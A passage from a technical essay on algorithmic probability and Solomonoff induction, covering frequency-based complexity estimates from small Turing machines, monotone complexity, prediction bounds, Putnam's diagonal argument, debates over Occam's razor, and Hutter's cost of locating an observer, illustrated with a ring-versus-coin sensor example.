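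Ordinary programming languages have freedom of this kind. If ten lines of a program can stand in any order, there are $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ ways to arrange them. Counting only one arrangement makes the hypothesis look 21.8 bits longer than it should. A rival hypothesis whose lines work in only one order has no such penalty. In principle, we should either count all the arrangements or use an encoding that doesn't record the order. The coding theorem won't help here, since 21.8 bits is probably far less than $c$.

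### Estimating complexity from the outputs of small Turing machines

If $K(x)$ is close to $-\log_2 m(x)$, one might estimate $K(x)$ by running many programs and counting how often each output appears. Counting at least gives different values to different strings of ten digits. A compressor is no use for strings that short, because its output is usually longer than the string.

*Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues, 2012) did this for all $22^{10}$ (about 26.6 trillion) Turing machines with five states and two symbols. Each machine starts on a blank tape, and if it halts, its output is the part of the tape it visited. The frequency of a string is the number of machines that output it divided by the number that halt. The researchers call this approach the Coding Theorem Method.

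The researchers didn't have to run every machine. Mirror-image machines produce mirror-image outputs, so they needed only one of each pair. They also skipped machines that obviously halt at once or never halt, which left 4/11 of the total. Of these, 42% had no instruction to halt, so they skipped those too. Running the other 5.6 trillion took 18 days on 25 processors.

They stopped each machine after 500 steps. Every four-state machine that halts does so within 107 steps, but one five-state machine halts only after 47,176,870. To see how many halting machines they were missing, they ran a sample of 12.3 billion machines for 5,000 steps, and only 50 halted after step 500. This sample is better evidence than the exponential curve they also fitted to the running times. From the curve they estimated that a halting machine has a chance of about $6 \times 10^{-173}$ of running past step 500, which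 can't be right, because the same curve implies that no machine should halt after 47 million steps. They put the proportion of late-halting machines in the sample below $1.8 \times 10^{-8}$, which is still larger than $1.13 \times 10^{-9}$, the frequency of the rarest string. The values at the bottom of their list are therefore less reliable than the rest.

The five-state machines produced 99,608 different strings, compared with 1,832 for the four-state machines. These strings included every string of up to 11 digits and all but two of the 12-digit strings. Among seven-digit strings, the most frequent were 0000000 and 1111111, and 0101010 and its complement, 1010101, were also near the top. The rarest were 0001011, 0010111 and their complements. This is roughly how most people would order them by simplicity. For the 1,832 strings that both sets of machines produced, the two rankings agreed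 well, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

The absolute values are much less convincing. The researchers suggest using the frequencies in Bayes' rule, starting from even odds, to decide whether a string came from a five-state machine or from a random process. They give a random string of $\ell$ digits the probability $2^{-2\ell}$. The table lists the frequencies they published for the string 1011 and for three longer strings based on it, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

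| String | Frequency | Estimated complexity in bits | Probability that it is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1011 | 0.0033 | 8.3 | 54% |
| 10111101 (followed by its mirror image) | $5.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 20.8 | 97% |
| 10111011 (repeated) | $4.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | 21.0 | 97% |
| 10110000 (followed by zeros) | $3.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | 21.4 | 98% |

Repeating 1011 to get 10111011 makes the pattern more regular, yet the probability that the string is random rises from 54% to 97%, mainly because the string is longer. Small machines rarely visit eight cells before they halt, so all strings of eight digits are rare among their outputs.

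The main objection to the method is that constants dominate for strings this short. Soler-Toscano and colleagues acknowledge that the constant in the invariance theorem can greatly affect results for short strings. Even Tromp's small universal machine takes 232 bits, while the longest string from the experiment is 49 bits long. The last three strings in the table differ by about half a bit, so any change of machine could reorder them. A second difficulty is that the coding theorem concerns a universal machine that reads coin tosses as its program, whereas the experiment gives equal weight to every machine of one size. Each of those machines takes $\log_2 22^{10} \approx 44.6$ bits to specify, more than enough to write out a 12-digit string.

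The agreement between four-state and five-state machines doesn't show that the choice of machine is harmless, because both are the same kind of machine. An earlier and smaller experiment, *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007), is more relevant because it compared Turing machines with cellular automata and found that the frequencies of four-digit blocks converged. The paper also reports similar frequencies in real-world data and presents this as support for the idea that nature performs computations. That inference seems weak, because blocks such as 0000 are common in any data where neighbouring values tend to be alike.

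The frequencies are best treated as a measure of how easily small Turing machines produce a pattern. This measure may well be useful for comparing short patterns, but we can't use it to determine whether a sensor's first dozen bits came from a ring or a coin.

### Streams that only begin with the record

The coding theorem applies to programs that output a string and halt, but an observer-relevant program outputs a stream that may go on forever. We can define both quantities for streams. Let $M(x)$ be the chance that a universal machine fed coin tosses outputs a stream that begins with $x$. Let $Km(x)$, the *monotone complexity* of $x$, be the smallest number of input bits that the machine has to read to output $x$. The machine may then go on to read and write more.

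As before, the shortest program alone ensures that $-\log_2 M(x)$ is at most $Km(x)$. Gács (1983) proved in *On the relation between descriptional complexity and algorithmic probability* that the difference between the two is unbounded, refuting Levin's conjecture that it would again be at most a constant.

The proof of the coding theorem fails for streams at the step that assigns codewords. When programs halt, the codeword for one output need not be related to the codeword for another. With streams, any program whose output begins with 10110 also has output that begins with 1011. The code space for each string must therefore contain the code space for its continuations, and a string has a short program only if enough of its space is in a single block.

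Gács's proof turns this into a game between two players, User and Server. User keeps requesting more memory for various items, and Server has to allocate it permanently without knowing which requests will grow. Suppose Server has given the first eighth of the memory to streams that begin with 00 and the next eighth to streams that begin with 10. User now raises the request for streams that begin with 0 to a quarter. Server can't extend the first eighth to a quarter because the next eighth is taken, so it has to allocate a different quarter, and the original eighth is wasted. If Server leaves gaps in case requests grow, User can make other requests grow instead. The proof of the coding theorem also wastes space, because each new codeword for a string makes the earlier ones redundant, but for separate strings the waste is at most half the space. With streams, the waste can build up from one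 level of continuations to the next.

Gács showed that, for infinitely many strings, the gap exceeds a version of the inverse Ackermann function of their length. This function does tend to infinity, but so slowly that its usual version stays below 5 for any record that could physically exist. Day replaced it with a function on the order of $\log_2\log_2 n$ for strings of $n$ bits. From above, Karpovich (2010), in *Monotone complexity of a pair*, gives the bound

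$$Km(x) < A + (1+\varepsilon)\log_2 A + \text{constant}, \qquad A = -\log_2 M(x),$$

for any positive $\varepsilon$. Shen and colleagues describe the known lower and upper bounds as still significantly different. For a year of video at a million bits per second, $\log_2\log_2 n$ is about 5.5 and $\log_2 n$ is about 45. Leaving constants aside, the largest gap for records of that length could be a few bits, which would hardly matter, or it could be enough to change the odds by a factor of $10^{13}$.

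The gap does not affect hypotheses with computable probabilities, such as the ring and the coin. Shen and colleagues prove that for any computable probability distribution $P$ over infinite streams,

$$Km(x) \le -\log_2 P(x) + c_P.$$

Here Server can compute in advance how much space each string will need. The whole memory is the interval from 0 to 1, and each string's interval is split between a next bit of 0 and a next bit of 1 in proportion to their probabilities. If 1 always has probability 0.9, streams that begin with 0 get the interval from 0 to 0.1, and those that begin with 11 get the interval from 0.19 to 1. Because each string's space is a single interval, it has room for a codeword at most two bits longer than $-\log_2 P(x)$. This follows because any interval contains the interval of some codeword at least a quarter as wide.

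The same method is used in data compression, where it is called arithmetic coding. Kolmogorov and his students had already used the idea in the 1970s to estimate the complexity of Russian texts. A reader assigned probabilities to the possible next letters at each step, and the experimenters summed the negative logarithms of the probabilities given to the correct letters. If the reader's guesses are computable, the total is an upper bound on the complexity of the text for someone with that reader's knowledge. The total is close to zero for a reader who knows the text by heart.

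An observer with two sensors might keep two separate records. For such pairs of streams, Karpovich found almost matching upper and lower bounds on the gap. It can reach any fixed fraction of $\log_2 n$ below 1, where $n$ is the combined length of the two records, and it can't be much larger than $\log_2 n$. For two records of a million bits each, $\log_2 n$ is about 21 bits. Even printing the two records bit by bit can take nearly that many extra bits, because one program has to divide its input between two outputs of unknown length. If the sensors instead write to a single file, one bit each per tick, the extra bits disappear, because the shortest program for a single stream of $n$ bits is never longer than $n$ bits plus a constant.

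## Predicting the next bits of a sensor's stream

Algorithmic probability $m$ poorly predicts what a running sensor will record next, because $m(x)$ counts only the programs that output exactly the record $x$ and halt. The ring program never halts, so it adds nothing to $m(x)$ for any $x$. We could add an instruction to stop after 80 bits, but then we would need a different program at every tick.

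The ratio $m(x1)/m(x)$ also fails as a probability that the next bit is 1. If $x$ is a row of 999,999 ones, then $x1$ is a row of a million, which may have a shorter program than $x$ on a machine with a short notation for powers of ten. The ratio could then exceed 1. We need $M(x)$ instead, which counts every program whose output begins with $x$.

### Monotone machines

A *monotone machine* reads its input and writes its output bit by bit, and can't change what it has written, so reading more input can only lengthen the output. Sterkenburg (2016) notes in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* that whatever an ordinary Turing machine can calculate, some monotone machine can calculate too. In this section, $U$ is a universal monotone machine on which the ring and coin programs still take 70 and 20 bits.

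At the moment when $U$ writes the last bit of $x$, it has read some string $p$ of input. Such a string is a *minimal program* for $x$. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* defines $M$ as a sum over these strings:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \text{ minimal for } x} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

No minimal program for $x$ is the beginning of another, so the Kraft inequality applies and $M(x)$ is at most 1.

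Suppose $U$ reads all 70 bits of the ring program before writing anything, then writes forever without reading more. The program then contributes $2^{-70}$ to $M(x)$ for every record $x$ of the sensor's cell, however long. The coin's program also has to read the record, so after $n$ recorded bits it contributes $2^{-(20+n)}$.

Any input that makes $U$ write $x0$ or $x1$ makes it write $x$ first, so $M(x0) + M(x1) \le M(x)$. The inequality is strict because some inputs make $U$ write $x$ and then nothing more. Sterkenburg sees a difficulty with interpreting the missing probability as something like the chance that the sensor breaks. If a binary record can represent any prediction problem, it could represent the breakdown as well.

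### A mixture of every hypothesis on a list

If we feed coin tosses to a monotone machine, its output starts with each string $x$ with some probability $\nu(x)$. The functions $\nu$ we get from all such machines are exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures on streams. They include the distributions for the true ring, the fair coin, coins with any computable bias, and a ring whose sensor sometimes misreads its cell.

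Like the universal prefix-free machine, $U$ can read a self-delimiting code $c_i$ for the number $i$ and imitate the $i$-th monotone machine on the tosses that follow. The tosses spell out $c_i$ with probability $2^{-\ell(c_i)}$, which gives

$$M(x) = \sum_i 2^{-\ell(c_i)}\,\nu_i(x).$$

This is a Bayesian mixture in which hypothesis $i$ has prior weight $2^{-\ell(c_i)}$ and likelihood $\nu_i(x)$. Rathmanner and Hutter use the weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ instead, which changes the result by at most a constant factor.

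The first formula for $M$ sums over programs that each output one definite stream, and the second sums over hypotheses that may be probabilistic. The two formulas agree because a probabilistic hypothesis is an average of deterministic ones. For instance, the fair coin is the copying program averaged over every bit sequence that could follow it.

The *representation theorem* extends this to the whole class of universal monotone machines. The mixtures these machines yield are exactly those with computable weights. The weights must be positive and have a sum of at most 1, but they need not decrease with program length. Much of the later argument about Occam's razor depends on this freedom in choosing weights.

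The mixture includes hypotheses that can stop producing output because no program can list all computable probability distributions without also listing machines that get stuck. A mixture of only the computable distributions would be easier to interpret, but including the machines that get stuck makes the list computable. The mixture is then lower semicomputable, so it belongs to the class it averages over.

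### The ring and the coin, tick by tick

To predict the next bit $b$ after the record $x$, we divide:

$$M(b \mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x)}.$$

The full sum is out of reach, but we can carry out the division exactly for two hypotheses. Keep only the ring, with weight $2^{-70}$, and the coin, with weight $2^{-20}$. We rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. After $n$ bits that all match the ring, its share of the probability is

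$$\frac{2^{-70}}{2^{-70} + 2^{-(20+n)}} = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{\,50-n}}.$$

The ring gives the correct next bit probability 1 and the coin gives it one half. Their average, weighted by these shares, is

$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + 2^{\,n-50}}.$$

The last column of the table shows the *log loss* for the next bit, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability in the previous column.

| Bits recorded | Ring's share | Probability of the correct next bit | Log loss in bits |
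|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $9 \times 10^{-16}$ | 0.5000 | 1.000 |
| 40 | 0.001 | 0.5005 | 0.999 |
| 45 | 0.030 | 0.515 | 0.957 |
| 50 | 0.500 | 0.75 | 0.415 |
| 55 | 0.970 | 0.985 | 0.022 |
| 60 | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 0.0007 |

For 40 ticks the predictions are barely better than guesses, even though the record has matched the ring throughout. Then they become almost certain within about 20 ticks. A longer ring program would delay this change but not make it more gradual, because each tick doubles the odds in favour of the ring.

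If bit 61 doesn't match, the log loss for that tick is 11 bits, because the mixture gave that bit a probability of about 0.0005. The ring's share drops to zero, and with only two hypotheses every later prediction is one half. The full mixture would recover, because it also contains a program that runs the ring and changes bit 61. That program might take 90 bits in all, including 10 for the instruction and 10 for the number 61 in the delta code. The coin's program and the record take 81 bits at that point, so if the later bits match the ring, the 90-bit program has equal weight nine ticks later.

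### Bounds on the total loss

The log losses for successive bits add up to the code length of the whole record, because the predicted probabilities multiply and each denominator in the product cancels the numerator from the tick before. After $n$ ticks the total is $-\log_2 M(x)$, where $x$ is the record so far.

Now compare $M$ with any hypothesis $\nu$ in the mixture, and let $w$ be its weight. By dominance, $M(x) \ge w\,\nu(x)$. Taking logarithms gives

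$$-\log_2 M(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \nu(x) + \log_2 \tfrac{1}{w}.$$

Predicting with $M$ therefore loses at most $\log_2 (1/w)$ bits more than predicting with $\nu$ from the start. The bound holds for every record of any length, whatever produced it. If $\nu$ is the coin, the total loss never exceeds $n + 20$ bits on any stream. Taking the ring as $\nu$ instead shows that the total loss on the ring's own stream never exceeds 70 bits, even if the sensor runs forever.

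For a deterministic stream we can turn this into a bound on the predicted probabilities themselves. Let $p_t$ be the probability that $M$ gives to the bit that arrives at tick $t$, and call $1 - p_t$ the shortfall. Since $1 - p \le -\ln p$ for any probability $p$, the ring's stream satisfies

$$\sum_t (1 - p_t) \;\le\; -\sum_t \ln p_t \;\le\; 70 \ln 2 \approx 48.5.$$

The infinite sum of shortfalls stays below 48.5, so the shortfalls must tend to zero and the predictions become correct. Whenever $M$ gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, the loss is at least one bit, so this can happen on at most 70 ticks. A probability of 0.99 or less means a loss of at least 0.0145 bits, which can happen on at most 4,827 ticks.

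In the two-hypothesis calculation, the shortfalls add up to about 25.3 and the total loss is about 50 bits. Both are below the bounds because rescaling the two weights raised the ring's prior share from $2^{-70}$ to about $2^{-50}$.

Many real sensors are noisy. Suppose the sensor misreads its cell one time in ten, at random, and that describing this noise takes 10 more bits. Even someone who knew the source would now give the correct bit a probability of only 0.9, so we have to compare $M$ with the true probabilities $\mu$. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that for any computable source $\mu$,

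$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{b} \bigl(M(b \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(b \mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\Bigr] \;\le\; K(\mu)\ln 2 + \text{constant},$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the record before tick $t$, $b$ runs over 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the streams that $\mu$ could produce. The proof again starts from dominance, which limits the expected extra log loss to $K(\mu)$ bits plus a constant. At each tick, the squared differences can't exceed that tick's expected extra loss in natural-log units.

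The bound for the noisy ring is $80 \ln 2$, or about 55, plus the constant. A tick at which $M$'s probability for a 1 is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the sum. Ignoring the constant, we should expect at most about 5,500 such ticks in an unlimited run.

If a predictor who knows the source expects to make $E$ errors, one who uses $M$ expects to make at most $E$ plus a multiple of $\sqrt{E}$ (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*). If the sensor misreads one tick in ten, the informed predictor makes about 100,000 errors in a million ticks, and the one who uses $M$ expects to make at most a multiple of about 316 more.

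These bounds for probabilistic sources require the source to be computable, but its behaviour can change over time. A ring that turned white after a million ticks would still be computable. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) rely on this in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* to study agents that predict one another while they all learn.

The convergence happens with probability 1 under $\mu$, so it can also fail on some streams, which together have probability 0 under $\mu$. Sterkenburg points out that for any two universal predictors of this kind, there are streams on which their predictions never converge to each other, although *Foundations of Probability Theory for AI* (2013) claims that the choice of machine makes relatively little difference once there are a lot of data.

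### What the bounds leave open at a single tick

A limit of 48.5 on the total shortfall doesn't determine when the shortfalls occur. $M$ could predict almost perfectly for a million ticks and then give the wrong bit a probability near 1 at the next tick, and the total would hardly change.

The ring that turns white after a million ticks shows how this could happen. If its program takes 100 bits, 30 more than the ordinary ring's, the ordinary ring has about a billion times its weight for the first million ticks. At the first tick after the change where the ordinary ring would have been black, $M$ gives white a probability of roughly $2^{-30}$, so the log loss is about 30 bits. This is within the stream's total bound of 100 bits, but the bound doesn't help an observer who needed the right answer at that tick.

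For computable streams, Rathmanner and Hutter do give a bound on each tick separately:

$$2^{-K(n)} \;\le\; 1 - M(x_n \mid x_{<n}) \;\le\; C \cdot 2^{-K(n)},$$

where $C$ depends on the stream but not on $n$. The upper limit is weaker than it looks. No number up to a million takes more than 28 bits in the delta code. If $C$ were $2^{30}$, the upper limit would therefore be above 1 for roughly the first million ticks, and every probability satisfies that.

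Because of the lower limit, the probability that $M$ gives to a 0 after a long row of ones is higher when the number of ones is easy to describe. It is higher after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because a program that changes its output after a million ones is shorter. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this behaviour, arguing that simple numbers often mark real changes. They add that people rarely know exactly how many observations they have made, so in practice the peaks in probability would blur. The second defence doesn't apply to a sensor that numbers its bits. In any case, the peaks are small, since the values $2^{-K(n)}$ add up to at most 1 over all $n$.

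An observer who already has a record $x$ of the first $n$ bits can get a better bound on future errors by replacing the complexity $K(\mu)$ with $K(\mu \mid x) + K(n)$. Suppose a camera keeps delivering the same image, which takes a million bits to describe. At the start, the bound is about 693,000. After one complete image, the record contains everything needed to describe $\mu$ except the instruction to repeat the image. If that instruction takes 50 bits and $n$ takes 28, the bound falls to about 54 plus a constant. But if the future will be very different from the past, knowing $x$ hardly shortens the description of $\mu$, and the bound stays close to its original value.

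### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no computable method of prediction can eventually predict every computable stream correctly. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt to reduce inductive reasoning to a formal logic.

Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. For any computable predictor, we can write a program that calculates the predictor's probabilities for the next bit at each tick and outputs a bit to which it gives probability one half or less. The resulting stream is computable, but the predictor's log loss on it is at least one bit at every tick, so its predictions never become better than chance.

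We can try this on the mixture of the ring and the coin, which is computable. At the first tick the mixture gives the ring's bit a probability slightly above one half, so the adversary outputs the opposite bit, which refutes the ring. From then on the mixture gives each bit a probability of exactly one half, even if the adversary outputs 1 every time and the stream is a single bit followed by ones forever. We could add a hypothesis for that stream, but the enlarged mixture would have its own adversary, with a program only slightly longer than the mixture's.

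$M$ predicts every computable stream correctly in the long run, so it can't be computable. Leike and Hutter derive its incomputability directly from dominance. If $M$ were computable, its adversary would produce a computable stream whose first $t$ bits had probability at most $2^{-t}$ under $M$. But $M$ assigns those bits at least the fixed weight of the adversary's program, however large $t$ is.

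### Predictions that are computable only in the limit

We can approximate $M(x)$ from below in the same way as $m(x)$, so the estimate never decreases. A prediction is a ratio of two such values, and its estimate can rise or fall as the estimates of the numerator and denominator increase. This makes $M$ a less satisfactory way around Putnam's argument than the one-directional estimates of $M(x)$ would suggest.

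Suppose the record has 60 bits and the search has so far found only the copying program, so the estimated probability of the ring's next bit is one half. The search then finds the ring program, and the estimate rises to 0.9995. Later it finds a 65-bit program that matches the record but predicts the other bit, and the estimate falls to 0.03. The estimates eventually settle, but nobody can tell when this has happened.

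Leike and Hutter were the first to prove that no method can approximate the predictions from below. Sterkenburg later gave a simpler proof. Suppose some program could approximate $M(1 \mid x)$ from below for every $x$. We run it in parallel on longer and longer rows of ones until its value for one of them exceeds one half. This must happen, because an endless row of ones is computable, so the probability $M$ gives to another 1 converges to one. We output that row and then a 0. We repeat this process forever, each time adding a new row of ones and a 0 to the stream so far. The resulting stream is computable, but infinitely often $M$ gives a probability above one half to a 1 just before a 0 arrives. This contradicts the convergence of $M$'s predictions on computable streams.

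The construction requires approximation from below, because only this guarantees that an estimate above one half stays above one half. Estimates that are correct only in the limit may later drop back to one half or below, so the proof doesn't rule them out. Functions with such estimates are called *limit computable*, and they include $M$'s predictions.

Repairing the missing probability doesn't make the predictions easier to compute. Solomonoff's repair divides $M(x0)$ and $M(x1)$ by their sum at every tick. This keeps their ratio, and Leike and Hutter note that the result predicts just as well, but it is still only limit computable. Another repair removes every program that eventually stops writing. This requires knowing which programs write forever, and on some universal machines the result isn't even limit computable.

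Sterkenburg concludes in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that $M$ evades Putnam's argument in one respect but not in another. An observer who must predict before the next tick has to stop the approximation. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the rule and the approximation together make a computable predictor, and that predictor has an adversary. If no computable rule decides, the observer has no method that anyone could carry out. We could instead give up on computability and treat $M$ purely as an ideal, but Sterkenburg asks why we would then not use the plain mixture of all computable distributions, which also converges and whose probabilities add up to 1.

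I think the objection rules out calling $M$ a prediction method. It weakens the bounds less, because $M$ can still be a standard for judging computable predictors. The usefulness of that standard depends on how those predictors are built, which is a question about practical approximations.

### Whether the bounds justify Occam's razor

Shorter programs have more weight in $M$, and predictions from $M$ converge to the truth. Many writers have concluded from these two facts that a preference for simple hypotheses leads to the truth.

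Hutter argues for favoring short programs without assuming that preference at the start. He assumes that every computable universe exists and that we are equally likely to be in the universe of any program of up to $L$ bits, where $L$ is very large. For simplicity, he also assumes that the observer sees the whole universe. We then count the programs that match the record. Unread digits at the end of a program don't change its output, so a program of $l$ bits has about $2^{L-l}$ versions.

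Take $L = 1{,}000$ and a record of 60 bits from the ring. The ring program has about $2^{930}$ versions. The copying program with the record attached takes 80 bits, so it has about $2^{920}$ versions. We are therefore about 1,024 times as likely to be in a ring world, which agrees with the shares in the table. In general, if the shortest program for the record has $l$ bits and the shortest that also produces a given future has $l'$ bits, the probability of that future is roughly $2^{-(l'-l)}$. The most probable future is approximately the one that the simplest matching program produces.

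Hutter stresses that the sampling itself doesn't favour simplicity. If anything, it favours long programs, since most programs of up to 1,000 bits are close to 1,000 bits long. He also shows that the lengths needn't be equally likely, as long as their probabilities fall more slowly than exponentially. He admits that the shortest program can mislead in theory, because the programs that match the record but continue completely differently can be nearly as numerous as those that agree with it. Keeping all the programs and weighting them by length avoids this problem.

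Sterkenburg replies that a program of $l$ bits has weight $2^{-l}$ only because the coin is fair. With a biased coin, length would not determine weight. If the coin landed on 1 nine times in ten, a program of seventy ones would have a weight of about 0.0006, and a program of twenty zeros would have a weight of $10^{-20}$. Yet Sterkenburg's *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) proves that this biased coin yields exactly the same class of universal semimeasures as the fair one, and so does any computable source of input that gives no single infinite stream a positive probability. The paper therefore calls the choice of a fair coin "only circumstantial". The appeal to indifference between programs of equal length depends on the same choice.

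The bounds also hold without the preference for short programs. If we swap the two weights, giving the ring $2^{-20}$ and the coin $2^{-70}$, the new mixture predicts the ring's stream almost perfectly from the first tick. On a stream of real coin tosses, it falls about 50 bits behind the coin hypothesis soon after the first mismatch, and never falls further behind. The original mixture ended up 50 bits behind the ring hypothesis on the ring's stream. Both mixtures converge on both streams because both give each hypothesis some weight, so the choice of weights only determines which stream has the extra 50 bits of loss.

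Sterkenburg's 2016 paper uses the representation theorem to restate the argument for the razor. Predictors based on $M$ are mixtures of all the hypotheses that some program can approximate from below, so to use one is to assume that the data come from such a source. The convergence theorem shows that these predictors are reliable if that assumption is true, which is no reason to believe that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal prediction*, also questions whether compressibility is a good measure of simplicity.

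Some preference for simplicity is unavoidable. Infinitely many hypotheses share a total weight of at most 1, so fewer than $2^{100}$ of them can have a weight above $2^{-100}$. By the coding theorem, computable weights can't exceed $2^{-K(\nu)}$ by more than a constant factor, so no computable prior can favour complex hypotheses in general. But the constant can be large enough to reverse the order of any two particular hypotheses, as it did when we swapped the ring and the coin. An unavoidable preference also needn't lead to the truth.

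Hutter's argument doesn't have this gap, because it contains a premise about which worlds are common. But the argument depends heavily on that premise. Hutter himself compares the premise, a uniform distribution over programs, with a uniform distribution over streams, under which every method predicts equally badly on average. He considers the assumption that the world has some computable structure about as safe as trusting classical logic. Even if he is right, the premise is stronger than that assumption, because a world can be computable without being a random draw from the programs of one machine.

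The disagreement matters most when the data can't distinguish between two programs, as with the ordinary ring and the one that turns white after a million ticks. Someone who reversed their weights would lose about 30 bits when the ring didn't turn white, and would predict it almost perfectly from then on. The convergence theorems allow either weighting. Hutter's premise, if accepted, supports the original weights.

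## Adding the cost of locating the observer in the world

The ring hypothesis takes 70 bits on $U$, and 60 of them generate the ring. Those 60 bits alone output the colours of all 1,024 cells at every tick, while the sensor records one bit per tick. If the program writes each row from left to right, its first 80 bits of output cover less than a tenth of one row, and there is no reason for them to match 80 ticks of a single cell. So the world program isn't an observer-relevant program, although it generates everything the sensor will ever record. Adding the other ten bits, which pick out the cell to read, makes it one.

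Adding the bits needed to locate the observer makes only a small difference in the ring. In some worlds, however, the observer's address takes more bits than the observer's record, and someone who counts only the bits in the world program will then prefer a theory that predicts nothing.

### Hutter's complete theories

Physicists use "theory of everything" for a theory that would cover all physical phenomena. Hutter argues that even a perfect one is incomplete until it locates the observer. His complete theory is a pair of programs. The world program $q$ outputs the whole universe as one long string $u$, which he compares to the file of a high-resolution 3D film. The extraction program $s$ has access to $u$ and outputs the observer's stream. Among the pairs whose stream begins with the record $x$, we choose the one with the smallest total length:

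$$\min_{q,s}\,\{\ell(q) + \ell(s) : U(s, U(q)) \text{ begins with } x\}.$$

The world may be infinite, so $q$ may never finish. The machine therefore starts with $s$, and whenever $s$ needs a bit of the world that $q$ hasn't written yet, it runs $q$ until that bit appears, then returns to $s$. If a bit never appears, the stream may have a gap, and a pair with a gap inside the record fails.

The extraction program specifies the camera's location and orientation, and how the camera turns what is in front of it into bits. Specifying the location therefore accounts for only part of $\ell(s)$.

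If the theory is probabilistic, $q$ computes a probability $Q(u)$ for each possible world, and $s$ computes the probability $S(x \mid u)$ that the observer in world $u$ records $x$. The pair gives the record the probability $P(x) = \sum_u S(x \mid u)\,Q(u)$, and the total to minimise becomes

$$\ell(q) + \ell(s) - \log_2 P(x).$$

For the sensor that misreads its cell one time in ten, the 10 bits that describe the noise belong in the extraction program, because the ring itself isn't noisy. If the sensor misreads the cell on 100 of the first 1,000 ticks, the total is $60 + 20 + 469 = 549$ bits, compared with 1,020 for the coin.

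On the usual view, quantum events are random, so every serious candidate for a theory of everything needs an enormous number of bits to specify the observed data. These bits cancel when we compare two theories that give the data the same probability. Hutter also mentions Jürgen Schmidhuber's suggestion that a short program generates the apparent randomness. Anyone who found that program could predict the events and do without nearly all of those bits.

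### A world that contains every string

Hutter's test case is a world made by writing the whole numbers in binary, one after another:

1 10 11 100 101 110 111 1000 …

Without the spaces, this is the binary version of Champernowne's number. A very short program generates it, say 30 bits on $U$. The string contains every finite string, including the sensor's record and the film of our universe from beginning to end. If a theory of everything only has to simulate the universe somewhere in its output, this program fully meets the requirement and is much shorter than any theory in physics.

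The extraction program has to specify where to start reading. Every string of $n$ bits occurs in the sequence with the same long-run frequency, $2^{-n}$, so an 80-bit record typically first appears around position $2^{80}$. Encoding that position in the delta code takes about 92 bits. After 80 recorded bits, the hypothesis therefore takes about 122 bits, while the coin takes 100 and the ring takes 70.

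Its predictions are no better than the coin's. A 1 follows the record as often as a 0 does, so the next bit rules out about half of the possible positions, and the first remaining position is typically about twice as far along. Specifying the position therefore takes roughly one more bit per tick, just as specifying the data does for the coin.

The extraction program could ignore the world and compute the ring's stream by itself. The pair would then predict perfectly, but the 30 bits for the world would be unused, so the ring hypothesis alone would be shorter.

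A less obvious case is the multiverse that contains every computable universe. One program can generate it by running all programs a few steps at a time and interleaving their outputs in one string. To find the ring in that string, the extraction program has to specify which program's output to read, so it must contain the ring's world program. If the multiverse program takes 40 bits and separating the interleaved outputs takes 20, the ring hypothesis grows from 70 bits to 130.

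Hutter concludes that a multiverse theory without an address predicts nothing, but that with the right address it is only a constant number of bits longer than the best theory physicists will ever find. The same applies to the 20 or so measured constants in the standard model of particle physics. In a multiverse where every set of values occurs somewhere, the constants move from the laws into the address, but we still have to specify them.

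### Moving the Earth from the centre

The geocentric model puts the observer at the origin, so its extraction program has little to do. In the heliocentric model, the extraction program has to pick out the Earth and convert positions around the Sun into directions seen from the Earth. Hutter compares the two on all the astronomical tables available in 1600. If both models fitted the tables perfectly, we should prefer the heliocentric one exactly when

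$$\ell(q_{\text{geo}}) - \ell(q_{\text{helio}}) > \ell(s_{\text{helio}}) - \ell(s_{\text{geo}}),$$

which means that it has to save more bits in the world program than it adds in the extraction program.

Neither model fitted perfectly, so Hutter adds to each a table that corrects every entry the model gets wrong, and includes the table's bits in the total. Observations that neither model tries to predict, such as the positions of carts in the street, add the same number of bits to both totals and cancel. The first heliocentric model did not predict better than the geocentric one, so its table would have been no shorter. Hutter considers it much simpler, but he doesn't calculate how many bits it takes, and Copernicus still used epicycles, the small circles that made the older model complicated. The heliocentric model's advantage became clear once Kepler's ellipses had shortened its table.

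Hutter counts the bits for locating a person in the modern universe. There are about $10^{11}$ galaxies with about $10^{11}$ stars each, and he multiplies by three to include stars that have burnt out. We can number all these stars by date of formation, since the world program supplies the dates.

| What the address picks out | Number of candidates | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun | $3 \times 10^{22}$ stars | 75 |
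| The Earth | 8 planets | 3 |
| One person | 7 billion people | 33 |
| Total | | 111 |

Hutter guessed that known physics takes 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, so the observer's address adds less than 0.1%. If the shortest program for physics is only a tenth as long, the address adds 0.7%. He concludes that the penalty for living at a random place in a large universe is tiny compared with how much theories of such a universe improve prediction.

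These bits are not negligible as a factor in the odds, though. An Earth-centred theory would need the 33 bits for the person but not the other 78. If it fitted the record equally well with a world program of the same length, it would be favoured by a factor of about $3 \times 10^{23}$. In practice the large universe is favoured, because an Earth-centred theory would need far more than 78 extra bits to explain why everything else in the sky moves as it does.

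### How copies change the location cost

We have so far given the ring hypothesis the sensor's correct address from the start. An observer who doesn't know the address has to consider 1,024 programs, one for each cell, and each has weight $2^{-70}$. The record gradually eliminates them. If $k$ cells still match, their programs have a total weight of $k \times 2^{-70}$, so the ring hypothesis as a whole takes

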